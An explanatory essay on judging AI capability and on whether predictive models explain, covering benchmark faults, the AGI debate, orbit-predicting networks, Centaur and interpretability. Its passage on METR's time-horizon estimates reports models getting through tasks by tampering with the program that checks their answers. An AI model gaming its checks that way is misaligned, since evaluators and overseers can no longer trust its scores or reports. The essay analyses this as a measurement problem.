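Firestone's distinction suggests a defence of the higher score. If a poor memory prevented the model from showing what it could work out, better software removed an obstacle, just as testing babies with a puppet show avoids the need for skilled hands. But remembering the right things is also part of solving a long problem, and OpenAI's engineers had designed some of the methods for doing that. The lower score is better for comparing models, and the higher one for predicting what a customer could do with Astra and that software. Since people can solve every environment, even a perfect score could show only that the machine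 had matched them.

Sometimes the benchmark itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, and a computer checks each solution by running tests on it. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The faulty tests lowered the models' scores while the exposure in training raised them, so adding or subtracting a few points would not correct the scores.

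Cheating also makes a high score harder to interpret. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it gave three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it counted cheating, and it did not regard the figures as robust. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves five honestly, fails two, and gets through three by tampering with the program that checks its answers. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the evaluators leave out those three attempts, its score is five out of seven, or 71%.

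All of these figures are valid. Someone who wants to know what the model achieves without cheating should count the tasks where it cheated as failures. But the model might have solved some of those tasks legitimately if it had been unable to cheat, so the lowest figure may understate its competence. Evaluators can find out only by closing the loophole and rerunning the tasks.

### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

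In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. As Johnson explains, they first argue that a generally intelligent machine doesn't have to be free of error or able to do every cognitive task, since no person is. They also deny that general intelligence has to work the way human intelligence does, or exceed it.

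Chen and colleagues divide the evidence into three levels. The lowest includes basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the next includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make. They think the leading models have reached the first two. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they argue that we infer other people's intelligence from their behaviour, without examining their brains, and should judge machines the same way.

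In the discussion on that page, the philosopher Tim Maudlin replies with the example of a look-up table. He argues that good answers from a person are strong evidence of intelligence because we know that people produce them in roughly the way we do. The same answers from a language model are weaker evidence because we know that engineers built it in a very different way. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* similarly argues that we assume other people think rather than infer it from their conversation.

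Maudlin is right that knowledge of how a machine works is relevant. But he also thinks language models prove that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe, which assumes that language models are unintelligent. The table lacks intelligence because somebody has prepared every reply. Nobody has done that for a language model, so its critics need a different reason to call it unintelligent.

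Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that "artificial general intelligence" originally meant flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues have lowered the standard to success on tests. They cite a comparison in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently.

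This difference is real and matters to anyone who relies on the answers. But a test that penalised confident errors would reveal it without a look inside the machine, so it is evidence that the usual tests are incomplete rather than that behaviour is the wrong thing to test. Marcus and his co-authors also point to the small economic effects of AI so far, which is less convincing, since a highly intelligent person may also take years to become useful to an employer.

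Chen and colleagues' argument is weaker when it comes to the body. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, notes that they define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. When critics mention tasks that involve movement, Chen and colleagues reply that requiring a body is a bias in favour of humans. But a definition based on what humans can do already has that bias, so they can't drop the physical tasks without changing the definition. Their conclusion is much more plausible for intellectual work that people can do through a keyboard.

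Even within those limits, they claim only that models match individual people. They did not argue in February that models had reached the highest of their three levels, and OpenAI's collection of new mathematical results came eight months later. In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) object to using individuals as the standard, because human intelligence is largely social and collective. On their view, a machine that outperformed every individual biologist would still have to outperform biologists working together, who share results, correct one another's mistakes and can use the same machine.

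## Whether a model that performs also explains

A machine could outperform every biologist without anyone learning from it how biologists think. Some people still hope to get from capable machines the theory of cognition that their makers lacked, because a working machine is far easier to study than a brain. This hope depends on whether a model that predicts something well also explains it.

In 1627 Johannes Kepler published tables for calculating the positions of the planets. They were accurate enough for him to announce that Mercury would cross the face of the sun on 7 November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi watched it do so from Paris. Kepler knew that planets move in ellipses, but he had no theory of gravity. Isaac Newton published one in 1687. In modern notation, the force between the sun and a planet is

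*F* = *G* · *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. With Newton's laws of motion, this formula gives Kepler's ellipses, and it also answers questions that his tables can't. For example, if a star had twice the sun's mass, a planet at the earth's distance from it would go round in about 258 days instead of 365.

A model *predicts* if it gives correct answers about new cases. It *explains* if it also identifies what those answers depend on, so that people can work out what would happen if something were different. Philosophers disagree about exactly how to define explanation, but this definition is enough to distinguish Newton's law from Kepler's tables.

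### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer, the usual design for large language models, to predict each position from the earlier ones. The model had 109 million weights, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems outside its training data.

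Vafa and colleagues tested what the network had learned by training it further on small sets of examples. In these examples, the answer depended in a simple way on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which determine a planet's path in Newton's mechanics. Someone who knows Newton's mechanics needs only a few such examples to work out the answer in other cases. But the network often gave similar answers for planets in very different states, and different answers for planets in similar ones.

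They also trained it to estimate the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples, and the estimates were poor. Finally, they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best matched the network's estimates. The program found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the program worked from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

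The network probably doesn't calculate cosines of cosines. The search program returns the best match it can find, and the best match to bad estimates is likely to be nonsense. But the experiment shows that a network can predict orbits almost perfectly and still be unable to apply to forces what it has learned.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with networks that had learned to predict moves in Othello. When they trained these networks to write out the board, the result was often wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The networks had learned enough about the board to predict the next move, which was all their original training rewarded.

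In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure with orbits partly to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and varied how many past positions the network could use. In simplified tests with one planet, they could read the gravitational force almost perfectly from the internal activity of a network that used only the last two positions. A network that used 100 positions mainly encoded the size and shape of the ellipse, as in Kepler's account of orbits. It also predicted orbits more accurately, because small errors in the positions affected it less.

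The better predictor was therefore further from Newton's explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that restricting networks to simple, local rules could help them discover physical laws. But they chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. Psychologists who want a network to reveal how people think don't know the answer in advance, so they can't choose the right restriction this way.

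### Chomsky and Norvig on language

At an MIT symposium in 2011, Noam Chomsky made a similar complaint about statistical models of language, which learn from text how probable words and sentences are. He objected to a notion of success that "interprets success as approximating unanalyzed data". He has elsewhere imagined replacing physicists with a computer that analyses endless film of what happens outside a window. The computer might predict what will happen there better than any physicist could, but nobody would have learned any physics.

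Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, responded to Chomsky's remarks in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He agrees that engineering success is not the only goal of science, but regards it as evidence that a model has got something right. He also denies that this notion of success is new, because scientists have always spent much of their effort on describing the world accurately. Even Newton's law of gravitation contains a number, *G*, that people can find only by measurement. Norvig thinks Chomsky accepts models with one or two such numbers but objects to models with a vast number of them.

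They also disagreed about what statistical models could do, which researchers could test. In 1957 Chomsky argued that a statistical model could not tell the grammatical sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse order, which are ungrammatical, because nobody had said either before. Fernando Pereira later trained a fairly simple model on newspaper text, and it assigned Chomsky's sentence 200,000 times the probability of the reversed one. Norvig got a ratio of about 10,000 with a cruder model trained on books from 1800 to 1954, all published before Chomsky's example.

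Chomsky was right about the simplest models, which use only a fixed number of preceding words. In "She never, ever, ever fiddles with electrical equipment", "fiddles" has to agree with "she", but with enough repetitions of "ever", "she" is no longer among the words the model uses. Norvig accepts this but points out that other statistical models do not have this limit.

One of Norvig's own examples shows how two equally accurate models can still differ. If *n* justices of the US Supreme Court all shake hands, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 handshakes. The court has nine members, so a table of the answers for zero to nine justices is just as accurate as the formula. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give the new answer, 45, and the table would have no entry for it. Norvig accepts that the formula may provide a better understanding, but he doesn't think scientists should prefer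 a simple theory that fits the facts badly.

Chomsky's best point is that linguists also want to know why human languages have the structures they do and lack others. A model that could learn any pattern equally well would not explain this, however well it predicted English. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on altered versions of English that resemble no human language, including some with scrambled word order. The models learned these versions less well than ordinary English. This is evidence that language models do not learn every pattern equally easily, but it doesn't show what makes human languages easier for people to learn.

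### Prediction in psychology

Norvig connects his dispute with Chomsky to a distinction that the statistician Leo Breiman drew in 2001. Some statisticians assume that a fairly simple process produced their data and try to estimate its details. Others use whatever method predicts best, without expecting it to resemble the process in nature. According to *Toward a Machine Learning Predictive-Oriented Approach to Complement Explanatory Modeling*, psychologists mostly follow the first, explanatory approach.

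In 2017 the psychologists Tal Yarkoni and Jacob Westfall argued that their field should put prediction first, even if its eventual goal is explanation. They worried about *overfitting*, in which a model matches accidental features of the data it was built from. Suppose a psychologist measures 50 people on 20 traits that have nothing to do with happiness, then finds the weights that best predict how happy those people are. On average, the formula will seem to account for 20/49, or about 41%, of the differences in happiness among them, but it will be useless for predicting anyone else's happiness. Yarkoni and Westfall therefore wanted psychologists to test each model on people whose data had not gone into it.

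*Putting Psychology to the Test*, a later paper that Yarkoni co-wrote, adds that real-world results rarely show psychologists their mistakes. Bridges fall down if engineers get their calculations wrong, but a psychologist can misunderstand a standard statistical test for years without finding out.

There is a strong case for testing explanations by their predictions. An explanation of happiness that fits only the 50 people in the original study is probably not an explanation. But a model can pass this test without explaining anything, as Kepler's planetary tables would have.

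### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, used prediction on a much larger scale. They collected data from 160 psychological experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than ten million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict the choices. They left its original weights unchanged and added new ones amounting to about 0.15% of the total. They called the result Centaur.

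Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had kept out of the training data. They scored each model by averaging −ln *p* over all the choices, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A lower score is better. Centaur scored 0.44, while models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments averaged 0.56. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared.

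Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. In a familiar task with magic carpets in place of spaceships, Centaur typically gave the choices people made a probability of about 60%, compared with 54% for the psychologists' model. In a gambling game with three options, the figures were 66% and 38%. That gap is large partly because they had fitted the psychologists' model to a game with two options, and it did not transfer well. Logical reasoning was a harder test, because they had left all such experiments out of the training. Centaur reached only about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama without the extra training.

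Critics soon found conditions in which Centaur behaves unlike people. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports tests by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues, in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people usually remember about seven. They also got it to give reaction times of one millisecond, which no person could achieve. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), they argue that the model lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition, and that successful prediction does not imply successful explanation.

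More data might correct the digits and the reaction times. Whalen, in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*, quotes Binz as saying that this is probably the worst version of Centaur there will ever be. But Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, raise an objection that better predictions wouldn't answer. They call Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it doesn't propose any mental steps that lead from a question to a choice. Psychologists have built other programs, such as Soar and ACT-R, that do propose such steps and so rule out some results. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories of events to become easier to recall simply because time passes. Orr and colleagues argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce data showing this impossible pattern as readily as real data. They add that if Centaur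 predicted badly, nobody would know whether to blame the training, the design of the network or any of its 70 billion weights, so its failure wouldn't refute any theory of cognition.

Orr and colleagues also object that Centaur has about 7,000 weights for every choice in the data. This is less convincing, because a model that had merely memorised its training data would not predict new participants' choices so well. Their argument about the brain is stronger. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted people's brain scans better than Llama's did, but they fitted a separate formula for each person and each brain region. Orr and colleagues reply that the match may show only that both the brain and the model carry information about the task. A written log of the experiment's events would probably predict some brain activity for the same reason.

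Binz and colleagues do not claim that Centaur is already a theory. They describe turning it into one as the next step, and give an example of how that might work. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts, some of whom were more reliable than others. Binz and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties.
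2. They wrote this strategy as a formula. It fitted the choices better than the three explanations in the original study, but much worse than Centaur did.
3. They looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with *fewer* positive ratings, which a more reliable expert had recommended.
4. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies.

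The first formula scored 181.7, the revised one 71.7 and Centaur 72.5 on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. The revised formula therefore fitted the choices about as well as Centaur, and people can understand it.

This is a good answer to the claim that Centaur has no value for theory. Bowers compares Centaur and the mind to a digital and an analogue clock, which can agree on the time although they work differently. But a clockmaker can use an accurate digital clock to discover that an analogue one is running slow. Researchers similarly used Centaur to discover that their first explanation was missing something and to identify which choices to examine. The new explanation still came from people who recognised a pattern in those choices. The task was also simple, with fewer than 100 participants, and it is much less clear that anyone could find such a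 pattern in how people understand a novel.

Centaur may also be useful without leading to a theory. Musslick (2025) compares a reliable simulator of experimental participants to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. AlphaFold helps biologists choose which drugs and proteins to investigate, although its predictions do not explain how a protein folds. Psychologists could similarly try an experiment on a simulator before recruiting participants.

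### Full access to a machine

Researchers trying to explain a trained network have a large advantage over neuroscientists because they can record and change every number in it. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much such access helps. They applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers understand completely, while it ran three video games.

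One of these methods imitates the study of brain damage. Jonas and Kording disabled the chip's transistors one at a time and checked which games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a neuroscientist might have concluded that the chip contained special transistors for *Donkey Kong*. In fact, these transistors help carry out elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, that only one game's program may happen to need. *A dynamical perspective* reports that the methods could not satisfactorily explain how the microprocessor worked.

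One can object that a brain is not much like a chip, and that a good neuroscientist would test specific hypotheses rather than apply standard methods one after another. But Jonas and Kording had complete and perfectly accurate recordings, so they did not fail for lack of data. Engineers understand the chip because they have concepts such as "adder" and "memory register", which belong to the middle of Marr's levels and describe what the transistors do together.

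*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside trained networks, has made some progress. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers and how it names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, which then led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced this activity with the corresponding activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is an explanation, though a small one, because it identifies something the answer depends on and how the answer changes with it. But their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the calculation.

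Other methods can suggest an explanation where there is none. Researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the first one's activity into "features" that people can label, such as mentions of Texas. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied this method to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. By the usual measures, the features were about as easy to interpret as those from trained models. A sensible label is therefore weak evidence about what a network has learned, unless researchers also change the feature and check that the answer changes as expected.

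Researchers also often find only what they look for. Liu and colleagues could read the gravitational force from their network because they already knew about it. They acknowledge that their method requires people to know beforehand what to look for, and that the network they examined did not produce Newton's equations. If another network predicted orbits using a quantity no physicist had thought of, researchers running the same search would miss it. This problem is likely to be worst for machines that exceed people, because they may do so by using ideas that people don't have.

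### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by self-play and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for ideas that chess players did not already have. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from weaker ones, and removed patterns that also seemed to appear in human games. To test each remaining pattern, they used it to select example positions and trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on them. They kept the pattern only if the weaker version learned to choose better moves in other positions of the same kind.

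Four top grandmasters then looked for the best move in a set of these positions, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried new positions that illustrated the same ideas. All four improved. The study is too small to measure the benefit reliably, and practice with similar positions may account for some of the improvement. But it is evidence that people can learn from a machine that exceeds them, even when nobody gave the machine the knowledge.

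The grandmasters learned from examples rather than from a stated principle, so they may have gained only tacit knowledge. Chess players could perhaps work out the principle later, as physicists did with the steam engine. Even then, it would explain good chess rather than human chess, because an idea that no human player had ever used can't explain how people play. For the same reason, people may learn a great deal about a task from a machine that exceeds them by new methods, but very little about their own minds.

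### Explanation without performance

People can also explain things they cannot predict or do. Geologists can explain most earthquakes by the slow movement of tectonic plates, but they cannot predict the day of the next one. A linguist may understand the grammar of a language she speaks badly. Charles Babbage understood the design of his Analytical Engine in great detail but never managed to build it.

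The same could happen with the mind. Researchers might discover how people understand a story and still lack a computer fast enough to run the procedure, or the years of experience a person brings to the story. Their theory might also be too general to predict what a particular reader will say. Psychologists' specialised models already predict people's choices less accurately than Centaur does, but they include explanations of those choices that other psychologists can test. Judging how well people understand the mind therefore requires looking at such tests as well as machines' scores, because the scores could keep rising for years without any progress on the theory.
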